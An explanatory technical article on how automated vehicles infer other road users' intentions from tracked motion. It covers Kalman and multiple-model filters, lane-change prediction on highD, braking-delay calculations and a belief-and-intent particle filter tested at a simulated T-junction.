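# Inferring the intentions of nearby road users from their motion to avoid collisions

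## What a vehicle observes and why early warning matters

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software controls the steering, braking and acceleration for some or all of a journey. It usually cannot ask nearby human drivers, cyclists, pedestrians or other automated vehicles what they are about to do. Human drivers face the same difficulty and mostly cope. When the car ahead slows and drifts towards the centre line, for example, the driver behind expects a turn, even without an indicator. Intention inference is the attempt to have software draw such conclusions from measured motion, early enough to avoid a collision.

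The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose decisions we discuss. A road user is a pedestrian, a cyclist, a driver with their vehicle, or another automated vehicle moving near the ego vehicle.

### From sensors to evasive action

Inferring intentions begins with the sensors, which have different strengths and weaknesses. Cameras capture enough detail to recognise a cyclist or a traffic light, but lose much of it in poor light. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in darkness but works less well in heavy rain or snow. Radar has a range of about 250 m and uses the change in frequency of the returning wave to measure directly how fast an object is approaching or receding.

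Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, describe a cascade of detection, tracking and prediction as one of the most common ways to process these signals. Detection software finds the objects in each sensor frame. Tracking software links the detections over time into a track, the sequence of positions, headings and speeds for one road user. Prediction software uses roughly the last 10 to 20 entries in the track to forecast a future trajectory, or several with probabilities. Many systems infer the road user's intention as an intermediate step. Another program compares the forecast with the ego vehicle's path and estimates the danger, often as a time to collision, the time left before the vehicle and the road user touch if each moves as predicted. Finally, the planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's trajectory, brakes, steers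 or carries on.

An error near the start of this chain affects everything after it. A false detection can start a "ghost" track, and the planner then receives a forecast for a road user who does not exist. Missing detections can cause the tracker to give a road user a new identity. In *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network*, Lim, Paek and Kong (2026) removed 10 per cent of the measurements from recorded radar data, and the number of these identity switches rose from 519 to 711. With 20 per cent removed, it reached 1,146. After a switch, the tracker has either no history for the road user or someone else's. Forecasting models are poorly prepared for such errors because developers usually train them on clean reference tracks, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out.

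### Intention and trajectory

A manoeuvre is a short, purposeful movement, such as changing lanes, turning left or stopping at a line. An intention is the manoeuvre a road user is trying to carry out, and a trajectory is one way of carrying it out. A driver who intends to turn left may turn without stopping or wait ten seconds for a gap, so the same intention can produce very different trajectories. Two cars with different intentions can also follow nearly identical trajectories until they reach the junction.

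*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) formalises this distinction. Each driver has a physical state x (position, orientation, velocity) and an internal state b (goals, habits, a mental picture of the surroundings). The ego vehicle's observations z depend on the physical states of the road users around it and never directly on b. But b determines which actions a driver chooses, and those actions change x, so observed motion carries information about b. The manoeuvre a driver intends is part of b, and estimating intention means computing a probability for each possible manoeuvre at the present moment, given all the observations so far. Forecasting means predicting x at future moments. Both calculations use the same observations, but an accurate estimate of intention does not guarantee an accurate forecast, or vice versa.

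The cues in a track are speed, acceleration, heading, position in the lane and yaw rate, which is how fast the heading is changing. Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier (2014), in *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles*, add the turn signal, the layout of the road, the traffic rules and the driver's head movements. Most cues are ambiguous on their own. A car that slows before a junction may be about to turn, give way or stop for a passenger. If it also moves to the left of its lane and its heading starts to change, a turn becomes more likely.

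How early a driver's intention can be inferred from motion depends largely on what counts as an intention. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, treat intention as something that develops gradually and becomes visible as the situation unfolds. *Mind2Drive* (2026), which infers drivers' intentions from brain signals, however, argues that inference from motion stays tied to the moment when movement begins. Kılınç and colleagues label a driver as intending a lane change at a given moment if one occurs within the next few seconds, using limits from one to six seconds. This definition lets researchers score predictions against a recording, but it labels a driver who meant to change lanes and then decided against it as having meant to stay.

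### Forecasting from physics alone

The simplest forecasts leave intention out. Under the constant-velocity model a road user keeps its present speed v and heading ψ, so that after t seconds it has moved from (x₀, y₀) to

x = x₀ + v·t·cos ψ

y = y₀ + v·t·sin ψ

The constant-turn-rate model keeps the speed fixed but lets the heading change at a steady yaw rate ω:

x = x₀ + (v/ω)·[sin(ψ + ωt) − sin ψ]

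y = y₀ + (v/ω)·[cos ψ − cos(ψ + ωt)]

The path is an arc of a circle with radius v/ω. As ω approaches zero, the arc straightens and the equations become those of constant velocity. Neither model is specific to cars, and *Maritime Vessel Tracking* (2025) uses both to project the positions of ships.

For a car moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and turning at 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second), the two models' predicted positions differ by 1.5 m after one second and by about 13 m, or several lane widths, after three. The yaw rate is therefore very useful once the turn has begun, but it doesn't help just before the turn, when ω is still zero and both models place the car 30 m straight down the road after three seconds.

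Either model needs a starting position, speed and yaw rate, and sensors supply these with noise. The usual remedy is the Kalman filter, a procedure that carries forward a best estimate of the state, x, together with a matrix P describing how uncertain the estimate is, on the assumption that errors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It alternates between two steps. The prediction step moves the estimate forward with the motion model:

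x⁻ = F·x

P⁻ = F·P·Fᵀ + Q

F is the motion model written as a matrix, which under constant velocity adds speed multiplied by elapsed time to the position. Fᵀ is its transpose, and Q is an allowance for the ways real road users depart from the model, so the uncertainty normally grows. When a measurement z arrives, the update step corrects the prediction:

K = P⁻·Hᵀ·(H·P⁻·Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K·(z − H·x⁻)

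H selects the quantities the sensor measures, and R describes the sensor's noise. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 20 m away, with a variance of 4 m², and the radar measures 21 m, with a variance of 1 m². The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 20.8 m. Its variance is 0.8 m², lower than the variance of either the prediction or the measurement. The correction also changes the estimates of quantities the sensor did not measure. In the tracker of Lim and colleagues, the filters receive only positions, but errors in position and speed are correlated in P, so an unexpected position also shifts the estimated speed.

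To forecast, the software repeats the prediction step with no updates in between, which produces a central trajectory with a region of uncertainty that widens at each step. How fast errors grow depends on which quantities the software extrapolates. *SANDO* (2026), a system for planning trajectories among moving obstacles, tracks obstacles with a constant-acceleration model but forecasts their motion with constant velocity, because the effect of an acceleration error grows faster with time. An error δv in speed displaces the forecast by δv·t, while an error δa in acceleration displaces it by ½·δa·t². An acceleration estimate that is wrong by 1 m/s² therefore shifts the forecast by half a metre after one second and 4.5 m after three. Acceleration is also hard to estimate well, since it comes from differentiating noisy positions twice.

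*Will the Pedestrian Cross?* (2014) compared a Kalman filter, a blend of several such filters and two richer models that also used the pattern of movement within the image. The test data showed pedestrians approaching a kerb, filmed from a vehicle. All four methods were about equally accurate while people kept walking. Around the moment of stopping, the richer models predicted the pedestrian's position 10 to 50 cm more accurately, up to 0.77 seconds ahead. This difference matters because an error of 30 cm can decide whether a pedestrian appears to be inside or outside the vehicle's path, as Kooij, Schneider and colleagues note in *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (2014). They also explain that even a filter that can switch between a walking model and a standing model lags, because it switches only after enough measurements are inconsistent with the current model.

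### One track, several futures

The same past can lead to different futures, which is a harder problem that a faster filter would not solve. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a lane whose arrows permit both going straight and turning left. Until the driver signals or begins to turn, a forecast has to include both possibilities. Each distinct future in a forecast is called a mode.

A single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution cannot represent two distinct manoeuvres. If the car travelling at 10 m/s is equally likely to go straight or begin its turn now, in three seconds it will be either close to the straight-ahead line or about 12.6 m to the left of it. A Gaussian fitted to both outcomes peaks halfway, 6.3 m to the left, where the car will almost certainly not be. If each manoeuvre on its own has a sideways standard deviation of 1 m, the fitted Gaussian's is more than 6 m, and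 it gives the two real destinations only about a fifth of the probability density they should have. A planner that relies on the peak will avoid an empty patch of road, and one that treats the whole curve as occupied will have no clear path through the junction.

The fix is to use a weighted sum of distributions, one for each mode, with weights that add up to one. Lefèvre and colleagues describe a similar approach that uses banks of Kalman filters, each with its own motion model and weighted by how well it fits the latest measurements. In the radar tracker of Lim and colleagues, the root-mean-square error in the predicted next position was 6.2 m with constant velocity alone, 3.1 m with constant acceleration alone, and 2.5 m with a blend of the two and constant turn rate. Adding a small neural network to the bank cut the error to 1.1 m. Errors of several metres in a single step are large,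 probably in part because each position in the data is the average of an object's radar reflections, so the ranking matters more than the sizes. But the filters in such a bank correspond to kinds of motion, and the turning filter gains weight only when the car has started to turn. Before then, the weights of "turns left" and "goes straight" have to come from another source.

Lefèvre and colleagues organised the whole field around this gap. Their survey has three families of models:

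- Physics-based models, such as those above, forecast from the laws of motion alone.
- Manoeuvre-based models first work out which manoeuvre the driver intends and then forecast a trajectory that would carry it out. They treat each vehicle as if it moved independently of the others.
- Interaction-aware models also represent the influence that road users have on one another.

Two cars at a junction illustrate the difference between physics-based, manoeuvre-based and interaction-aware forecasts. A physics-based forecast projects both cars forward at their current speed and orientation. A manoeuvre-based forecast has one car going straight and the other turning left, possibly through the same spot at the same time. An interaction-aware forecast has the same two manoeuvres, but uses the traffic rules to constrain how the cars move together.

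According to the survey, physics-based models are useful for predicting "less than a second" ahead, because they cannot anticipate changes in motion caused by a manoeuvre or another vehicle. This figure is a judgement drawn from the literature, not a measured threshold. Constant velocity may hold for much longer on an empty motorway and can fail sooner at a junction. In 2025 Abdel Madjid and colleagues still rated these models as efficient at short range, and saw an advantage in their short memory, which lets them adapt quickly to an abrupt manoeuvre. In 2014 the objection to interaction-aware models was that they took too much computing to run in real time, but later work with neural networks has greatly eased this limit.

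### What a fraction of a second is worth

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian steps into its path 15 m ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

v·τ + v²/(2a)

where τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The second term comes to 12.1 m, which leaves 2.9 m for the delay, and at this speed the vehicle covers 2.9 m in 0.21 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds it stops just short of the pedestrian. With 0.7 seconds it has used up 9.7 m before slowing at all, and it strikes the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

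The two delays are realistic. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites 170 milliseconds for an automatic system to detect the need to brake, and a total of about 700 milliseconds for a human driver to sense and respond. The injury formulas in Monfort and Mueller's *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (2024), fitted to 202 crashes, can be used to estimate the risk to a pedestrian at each speed. They give a 50% chance of at least moderate injury at 35 km/h. The risks below assume a pedestrian and a vehicle with the average characteristics of the sample, which excluded children under 16.

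| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Speed at impact | Risk of at least moderate injury | Risk of at least serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | none (stops 0.2 m short) | none | none |
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 16 km/h | 18% | 5% |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 29 km/h | 38% | 15% |
| 0.7 s | 9.7 m | 37 km/h | 56% | 28% |

The first tenth of a second of delay beyond the limit adds 16 km/h to the impact speed, more than any later tenth, because braking removes most of the speed in the last few metres and a delay takes those metres away. The calculation slightly overstates how well the vehicle brakes, since real brakes need time to reach full force.

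The time an automated vehicle spends confirming what a pedestrian intends adds to its delay, even if its electronics are fast. A vehicle that can react in 0.2 seconds but watches a pedestrian for another half-second before concluding that they are stepping out is back at 0.7 seconds and 37 km/h. If it reaches that conclusion half a second before the step, it gains 6.9 m in which to respond.

Forecasts based on physics alone are useful for only about a second, which is less time than a car needs to stop. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds after the brakes act, so even with a short delay the ego vehicle must know what will be in its path nearly two seconds ahead. Braking at a gentler 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds and 32 m. Over these longer times, physics alone is enough only if other road users carry on as they were, which is the practical reason for trying to infer their intentions.

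Braking at every suspicion would cause many needless stops. If the ego vehicle brakes whenever the chance of a pedestrian stepping out reaches 10 per cent, then at that threshold nine stops in ten are for people who would have stayed on the kerb. Needless braking annoys passengers and holds up traffic, and hard braking creates an emergency for the driver behind, whose response is delayed by 0.7 seconds. *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?* (2020) describes the aim for warning and braking systems as intervening early enough to avoid the collision but not so early that it upsets the driver. A braking threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. If events forecast at 10 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, the vehicle is taking a greater risk than its designers chose. Makers of the first pedestrian braking systems were very cautious about false alarms. Kooij and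 colleagues reported in 2014 that the systems then on sale gave more weight to where a pedestrian was than to where they might go, which reduced unwanted braking but lost much of the warning time that a forecast could have provided.

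## Recognising a manoeuvre from the first part of a track

To predict further ahead than physics alone allows, the ego vehicle has to recognise a manoeuvre from a track that shows only its beginning. The usual test case for vehicles is the lane change, and Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complain in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* that most datasets offer little else. Lane changes are convenient to study because a driver on a motorway has three options (keep the lane, change left, change right) and large recordings exist. Many recent studies use highD, a dataset of drone footage filmed above German motorways at 25 frames per second. According to *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025), highD covers over 110,000 vehicles and about 45,000 km of driving, with position errors below 10 cm,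 and contains around 5,600 complete lane changes.

### Comparison with typical trajectories

One way to recognise manoeuvres is to store a typical trajectory, or prototype, for each one. Developers sort recorded trajectories into groups of similar shape and average each group. At a junction, a map already lists the possible manoeuvres. For motorways, *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) uses a clustering procedure to find the number of groups. The software compares a new track with the matching stretch of each prototype, for instance by the average distance between corresponding points. It outputs either the closest prototype, whose remaining part serves as the forecast, or several prototypes with weights.

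Plain distance takes no account of how much drivers vary. A Gaussian process does, because it replaces the single typical curve with a probability distribution over curves. Each manoeuvre has a mean curve m(t) and a covariance k(t, t′), which describes how strongly deviations from the mean at two times go together. If the track so far consists of positions y at times T, the forecast for a later time t* is

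y* = m(t*) + k(t*, T)·[k(T, T) + σ²I]⁻¹·(y − m(T))

where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. In words, a car that has so far run 20 cm to the left of the typical curve will probably stay somewhat to the left of it. The same quantities give the likelihood of the track under each manoeuvre, so the software can rank the manoeuvres as well as extrapolate them.

These methods have trouble with timing, because the trajectory of a car that waits before turning is far from the prototype for a car that turns without waiting. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* describes a workaround that uses fixed thresholds to detect these waits, then ignores the waits. A Gaussian process can avoid the problem by relating location to velocity instead of time to position, but doubling the training data multiplies the computation by eight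 in a simple implementation. The Gaussian process also contains no limits on steering or grip, so it can produce trajectories that no car could drive. Prototypes from one junction are useful only at junctions with a similar layout.

### Classifiers

A classifier takes a fixed list of numbers and returns a probability for each manoeuvre, without storing any trajectories. Kılınç and colleagues use 16 numbers: the car's speed and acceleration along and across the road, plus the gap and relative speed to six neighbours (one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each adjacent lane). Their classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score f for each manoeuvre, and converts the scores for keeping (K), left (L) and right (R) into probabilities. For a left change,

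P(L) = exp(f_L) / [exp(f_K) + exp(f_L) + exp(f_R)]

Training adjusts the trees until the manoeuvre that followed in the recordings tends to receive a high probability.

Hidden neighbours can mislead such a classifier. If a lorry hides a car in the next lane and the software fills in the values for an empty lane, the input wrongly shows room for a lane change. Kılınç and colleagues tested this by removing 80% of the readings about neighbours. When they filled the gaps with empty-lane values, balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the three manoeuvres, fell from 94.3% to 92.0%. When they repeated the last known values instead, it fell from 94.5% to 94.1%.

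A classifier that looks at one frame at a time can also change its output from one frame to the next. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, instead gave neural networks between one and three seconds of track. Transformers, networks that compare each moment in the track with all the others, did better than the two older designs tested. A longer track did not reliably help. For predicting lane changes up to six seconds ahead, one transformer was right 85.2% of the time with one second of track and 82.8% with three, although requiring three seconds also left fewer training examples.

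### Adding up evidence with Bayes' rule

Another way to give the software a memory is to carry a probability forward and revise it with each reading. Bayes' rule says how:

odds after = odds before × P(reading | changing) / P(reading | keeping)

The starting odds should reflect how rare lane changes are. The highD data contain one complete lane change for every 8 km driven, or one every 4.8 minutes at 100 km/h, so a given car has about a 2% chance of changing lanes in the next six seconds.

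Suppose the evidence is the car's sideways speed towards the line. For illustration, suppose also that this speed follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15 m/s among drivers keeping their lane, since nobody drives perfectly straight. Among drivers changing lanes, the mean is 0.5 m/s and the standard deviation 0.25 m/s. If the sensor measures 0.3 m/s, the probability density of that reading is 1.16 for changing and 0.36 for keeping, so the odds of a lane change rise by a factor of 3.2 and its probability goes from 2% to 6%. If the next four readings are also 0.3 m/s, the probability rises to 17%, 41%, 69% and then 88%.

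The starting point matters a great deal. From even odds, a single reading of 0.3 m/s would have given 76%.

Drivers can also change their minds between readings. A hidden Markov model allows for this by treating the intention as a hidden state that may switch at each time step. In the version of Kılınç and colleagues, the probability of intention I at time t, given all the observations O in a recent window, is

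P(I_t | O up to t) ∝ P(O_t | I_t) · Σ P(I_t | I_{t−1}) · P(I_{t−1} | O up to t−1)

The sum runs over the three possible previous intentions, and the switching probabilities P(I_t | I_{t−1}) come from counts in the training data. If a driver has a 1% chance per step of abandoning a lane change, the probability of a lane change cannot be much above 99% when the next reading arrives, however long the earlier evidence has supported it. Earlier systems also used hidden Markov models, but with a separate model for each manoeuvre. Each model described its manoeuvre as a chain of events, and the software picked the model under which the observations were most likely.

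The likelihood P(O_t | I_t) is the weak part of the filter. Kılınç and colleagues first fitted it with a mixture of bell curves, which handled 16 inputs so poorly that removing 40% of the readings about neighbours raised balanced accuracy from 89.8% to 92.2%. They then used the tree classifier, converting its probability for each manoeuvre into a likelihood by dividing it by that manoeuvre's share of the training data. The filter's prediction changed about a third less often than that of trees given the last ten frames at once, at similar accuracy. Memory helped most when the sensors stopped detecting the car. In a test that included such gaps, the accuracy of the bell-curve version rose from roughly 65% to 85% when the filter used at least 3.2 seconds of history.

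Both the worked example and the hidden Markov model multiply likelihoods as if each reading were independent. At 25 frames per second, five readings span only 0.16 seconds, and a car's sideways speed hardly changes in that time. A driver who happens to be wandering at 0.3 m/s therefore produces five similar readings, and the calculation counts one coincidence five times. If the five readings carry as much information as two independent ones, the probability should be 17% instead of 88%. If the drift lasts half a second, multiplying the likelihoods raises the probability above 99.99%, even though the movement may be ordinary wandering.

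Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption holds only approximately. Calibration, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in held-out data, is a partial remedy. For the tree-based filter, their best calibration method reduced the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency from 5.6 to 2.2 percentage points. But the test data contained equal numbers of left changes, right changes and lane keeping, so the odds of a lane change started at 2 to 1. A calibrated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, only 4.5 times higher. On a motorway where the starting probability of a lane change is 2%, the same evidence would give a probability of about 8%.

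### Filters that switch between motion models

The interacting multiple model filter applies the same reasoning to a bank of Kalman filters. For lane changes, one filter might assume that the car stays near the lane centre and another that it moves sideways at a steady speed. The sensor's position measurements go in, and a blended position and speed come out, along with a probability for each motion model. Every cycle has four steps:

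1. The software blends the filters' previous estimates, using the probability that a driver has switched from one kind of motion to another. Each filter gets its own blend as a starting point.
2. Each filter runs its usual prediction and update steps.
3. The software calculates how likely the measurement was under each filter's prediction. A large error lowers the likelihood, though less so if the filter was already uncertain.
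4. It multiplies each filter's switching-adjusted probability by that likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one.

The blending in step 1 lets a filter that has been wrong for some time recover quickly when its kind of motion begins, but the method still has to wait for evidence. A car drifting at 0.3 m/s moves 1.2 cm between frames, too little to detect when the measurement error is 10 cm. After one second it has moved 30 cm, which is hard to explain as noise.

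### How many seconds before the line

De Cristofaro and colleagues point out that a car's lane number in highD changes when its centre crosses the line. Lead times are normally measured back from that moment. The table shows how often the software correctly predicted whether a car would change lanes within a given number of seconds, and in which direction. Half the test cases were lane changes. The transformer received two seconds of track as input. The studies used different test samples, so small differences between columns mean little.

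| Change within | Trees with Bayesian filter (Kılınç and colleagues) | Bell curves with Bayesian filter (Kılınç and colleagues) | Transformer (De Cristofaro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 99.5% | 95.1% | not tested |
| 2 s | 99.2% | 98.0% | not tested |
| 3 s | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 95.2% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 91.8% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 89.2% | 80.6% | 83.9% |

All three methods are very accurate up to three seconds before the crossing and less accurate beyond that. The bottom row overstates their accuracy at longer range, because "within six seconds" includes cars that are about to cross. De Cristofaro and colleagues drew the moment of prediction evenly from the whole interval, so half of their six-second cases were within three seconds of the crossing.

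Testing on equal numbers of lane-change and lane-keeping cases understates the share of alarms that would be false in real traffic. With a four-second limit, the best filter of Kılınç and colleagues recognised about 93% of lane changes and wrongly flagged 1.7% of lane-keeping cases, so nearly 99% of its lane-change predictions were correct in the balanced test. If only 200 of 10,000 moments in real traffic preceded a lane change, the filter would flag about 185 of those and about 167 of the others, and barely half of its lane-change predictions would be correct. The 1.7% comes from samples of only about 160 lane-keeping cases each, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

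Kılınç and colleagues also measured lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that 5% of lane-keeping tracks triggered an alarm at some point. They then counted the lane changes for which the correct alarm began at least a given time before the crossing and stayed on. The filter detected more of these lane changes than the same trees without memory when the required lead was up to about three seconds. At the longest leads, even brief correct alarms were rare.

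A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,200 false alarms across all of highD, nearly as many as there are lane changes. Each highD track covers about 400 m, so an ego vehicle watching six neighbours at 100 km/h would have a false alarm roughly every 50 seconds. That is far too often for hard braking but might be acceptable for easing off the accelerator.

### From manoeuvre probabilities to a trajectory

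Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, published in July, predict the manoeuvres and trajectories of up to six vehicles together. Their network receives three seconds of motion for each vehicle. It links vehicles in the same or adjacent lanes that are less than 100 m apart, and each link carries the gap, the relative speed and an approximate time to collision. The network learns how much weight to give each neighbour and each moment, and from this computes three manoeuvre probabilities π per vehicle. Three decoders, one for each manoeuvre, then propose a four-second trajectory Y, and the forecast is their weighted average:

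Y = π_K·Y_K + π_L·Y_L + π_R·Y_R

During training, one penalty discourages forecasts in which two vehicles come within 2 m of each other, and another discourages trajectories that don't match the predicted manoeuvre.

On highD, the root-mean-square position error after four seconds was 1.33 m, compared with 4.67 m for constant velocity and 1.89 m for the best competing method. The manoeuvre results are for fixed times before the lane number changes, which makes them easier to interpret than results for "within six seconds". They use the F1 score, which is high only if the system detects most lane changes and raises few false alarms. Three seconds before the crossing, the score was 91.2% for left changes and 89.5% for right changes, rising to 97.9% and 96.3% just before it. On older recordings from the American I-80 freeway, the three-second scores were 89.3% and 87.1%. Lane changes are also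 over-represented in the sample behind these scores, since 63% of the highD scenes centre on a vehicle about to change lanes.

The weighted average can again produce a forecast between two modes. If keeping the lane and moving left are equally likely and the lanes are 3.6 m wide, the forecast trajectory ends 1.8 m to the left, with the car straddling the line. Giving a planner the three separate trajectories and their probabilities would be better. Speed is also a concern, because the network needs 168 milliseconds per scene on a powerful data-centre processor, about four frames of highD video, while the tree-based filter of Kılınç and colleagues needs less than 0.02 milliseconds per frame on a laptop.

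### Intention or a movement already begun

Much of this "early" recognition probably detects a lane change that has already begun. In a lane 3.6 m wide, a car that starts from the centre has to move 1.8 m sideways before its own centre reaches the line, which takes 3.6 seconds at a steady 0.5 m/s. An alarm three seconds before this crossing therefore comes 0.6 seconds after the movement began. If the car is 1.8 m wide, its side reaches the line 1.8 seconds before its centre does, so an alarm two seconds before the crossing gives a driver in the next lane only 0.2 seconds before the car starts to enter that lane. Real lane changes begin more gently, so the movement usually starts even earlier.

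The drop in accuracy beyond three seconds fits this explanation, and so does a comparison by Kılınç and colleagues, which included a rule that predicts a lane change whenever sideways speed exceeds a threshold. The rule was the least accurate method at horizons of three seconds or more, and fell further behind as the horizon grew, but it was not the least accurate at one or two seconds. At short range, then, sideways speed provides most of the useful information. People seem to rely on visible movement too. Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020), in *The PREVENTION Challenge*, showed participants motorway videos and asked them to mark when a lane change was taking place. Most did so only after it had started.

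However, some manoeuvres can be anticipated before they begin. Information about neighbouring vehicles improved the tree-based filter most at long horizons, when there is often no sideways movement to detect. A driver closing on a slow lorry with a free lane alongside has a reason to change lanes, but this is weaker evidence than a decision to do so, because many drivers in that position will brake and stay in their lane.

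Fang and colleagues distinguish predicting behaviour, meaning what a road user will do, from predicting intention, which is deliberate and comes earlier. The labels in highD studies record what the car did, which makes it difficult to separate the two. Researchers also disagree about when a lane change starts. *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) notes that people perceive the start differently, and for one dataset it counts back three seconds from the change of lane. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* uses the moment when sideways speed passes 0.2 m/s. In the worked example above, drivers who are keeping their lane exceed that speed, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the start of a lane change that is known to have happened, but a poor way to detect one as it begins.

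Accuracy also depends on which tracks are included. In the three-second test of De Cristofaro and colleagues, a car that crosses the line after 2.9 seconds counts as changing lanes, while one that crosses after 3.1 seconds can count as keeping its lane, though their tracks may look the same. Asamoah and colleagues avoid these borderline cases by building their lane-keeping scenes around vehicles that are at least five seconds away from any lane change. They also discard tracks with two opposite lane changes within five seconds, as probable recording errors. This removes some noise, but it also removes any driver who moved over and quickly came back, a manoeuvre that is dangerous to misjudge. Even with these exclusions, the failures they show include small drifts within the lane that the network misclassified as the start of a lane change.

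Nearly all of these scores leave out drivers who want to change lanes but never do. *Using Drift Diffusion Model to Analyze Cars' Lane Change Decisions* (2025) tries to find them in 284 pairs of a heavy vehicle and the car following it. The car changed lanes in 41 of these pairs. The study sorts all the pairs into two groups by how the vehicles moved along the road, and assumes that every car driver in the group with most of the lane changes wanted to change lanes, including those who stayed. This assumption cannot be checked from the tracks alone.

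In dense traffic, a driver's wish to change lanes can be visible long before the change. *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior* (2020) describes drivers who steer slightly towards the marking, stay there, and then cross abruptly once they can reach a suitable gap. A filter that treats every reading as new evidence will soon assign a probability close to one that such a driver is about to cross, and may stay wrong for many seconds. It identifies the intention correctly, but the timing depends on whether someone in the next lane makes room.

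## Inferring what another driver has seen and whether they will yield

Correctly inferring another driver's manoeuvre may not be enough to decide whether to brake. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a main road and a car is waiting at a side road to turn left into its lane. A driver who has seen the ego vehicle will probably wait, while one who hasn't may pull out in front of it. Both intend to turn left, but the ego vehicle cannot observe whether the driver has seen it and has to infer this too. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) cites a US crash survey in which 7.8% of intersection collisions came from a driver's decision to turn with an obstructed view.

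### What the driver knows as a hidden variable

Hamlet and Crane (2015), in *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, infer a driver's intention and belief together. They use a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose arrows show what directly affects what, both within a time step and from one step to the next. The Kalman filter and the hidden Markov model are special cases. The general form can split the hidden state into separate variables, each with its own rule. In this network, every step of 0.1 seconds goes as follows:

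1. The positions of the two cars, and of anything between them, determine whether the other driver has a line of sight to the ego vehicle.
2. If so, the driver notices the ego vehicle with probability β and gets a slightly inaccurate impression of its position, heading and speed.
3. That impression updates the driver's belief B, which is a single assumed state for the ego vehicle, or empty if the driver has not noticed it yet.
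4. The driver accelerates and steers according to their own position and speed x, their belief B and their intention I, so the action is u = h(x, B, I).
5. Both cars move, with some random variation.

Hamlet and Crane set β to 0.05. The chance of noticing the ego vehicle within the first second is therefore 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. They assume the intention stays the same throughout the encounter.

The software has to work backwards through this chain, from observed movement to belief and intention. Hamlet and Crane use a particle filter because a Kalman filter is unsuitable when intention is a choice between distinct options and the equations are far from linear. A particle filter represents uncertainty by a large number of complete guesses, called particles. Each particle specifies the state of both cars, the driver's intention and the driver's belief. At every step, the filter moves each particle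 forward with the equations above, using new random draws, and weights it by how closely its predicted positions match the measured ones. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so those that match closely tend to be copied and the others dropped. The share of particles with a given intention and belief is the estimated probability of that combination.

Suppose there are 1,000 particles, 750 with a left turn and 250 with a right turn, and that drivers look for one second before acting. By then the driver has noticed the ego vehicle in about 300 of the left-turn particles and will wait. The driver will pull out in the other 450, and also in the 250 right-turn particles, because a right turn does not cross the ego vehicle's lane. The real car then moves forward half a metre. If position errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a particle that predicted no movement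 gets 4% of the weight of one that predicted the movement exactly. The new set has about 630 particles pulling out to the left, 350 turning right and 20 waiting. The car's heading will soon show whether it is turning left or right.

The filter can by chance lose every particle with the true intention. Because intention never changes in this model, later evidence cannot restore it, so the filter needs enough particles to keep representing intentions that seem unlikely.

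### The T-junction test

Hamlet and Crane tested the method in a simulated T-junction. The ego vehicle approached at 48 km/h with the right of way while another car stood at a stop sign, and its driver chose to turn left 75% of the time. They counted a run as a cut-off if the cars would have collided had the ego vehicle kept its speed. In one set of runs, the ego vehicle braked at 4.9 m/s² when the filter indicated that the driver meant to turn left and believed the road was clear. In the other set, it made an emergency stop once any part of the other car had entered its lane.

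| | Inferring belief and intention | Braking when the car enters the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cut-offs | 417 | 404 |
| Collisions | 9 | 213 |
| Cut-offs without a collision | 98% | 47% |

The filter recognised all 417 cut-offs, so in the nine collisions it presumably did so too late. It also correctly classified all 236 right turns and 334 of the 347 left turns in which the driver yielded. The other 13 were false alarms, in which the driver noticed the ego vehicle and braked at the last second. Knowing only which drivers meant to turn left would have been a poor guide to when to brake, since a planner that braked for all 764 of them would have made 347 needless stops.

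However, the simulated drivers follow the same equations as the filter, including the chance of noticing the ego vehicle and a hand-tuned rule for when to yield. The test therefore shows that the filter can recover hidden variables when its model of drivers is right. The model treats each tenth of a second as an independent chance to notice the ego vehicle, so after five seconds in plain view the probability that the driver has still not noticed it is only 8%. A real driver who glances once, misses the ego vehicle and then looks the other way may remain unaware of it for much longer. Real drivers also creep forward to see past a parked van, which the filter could mistake for pulling out.

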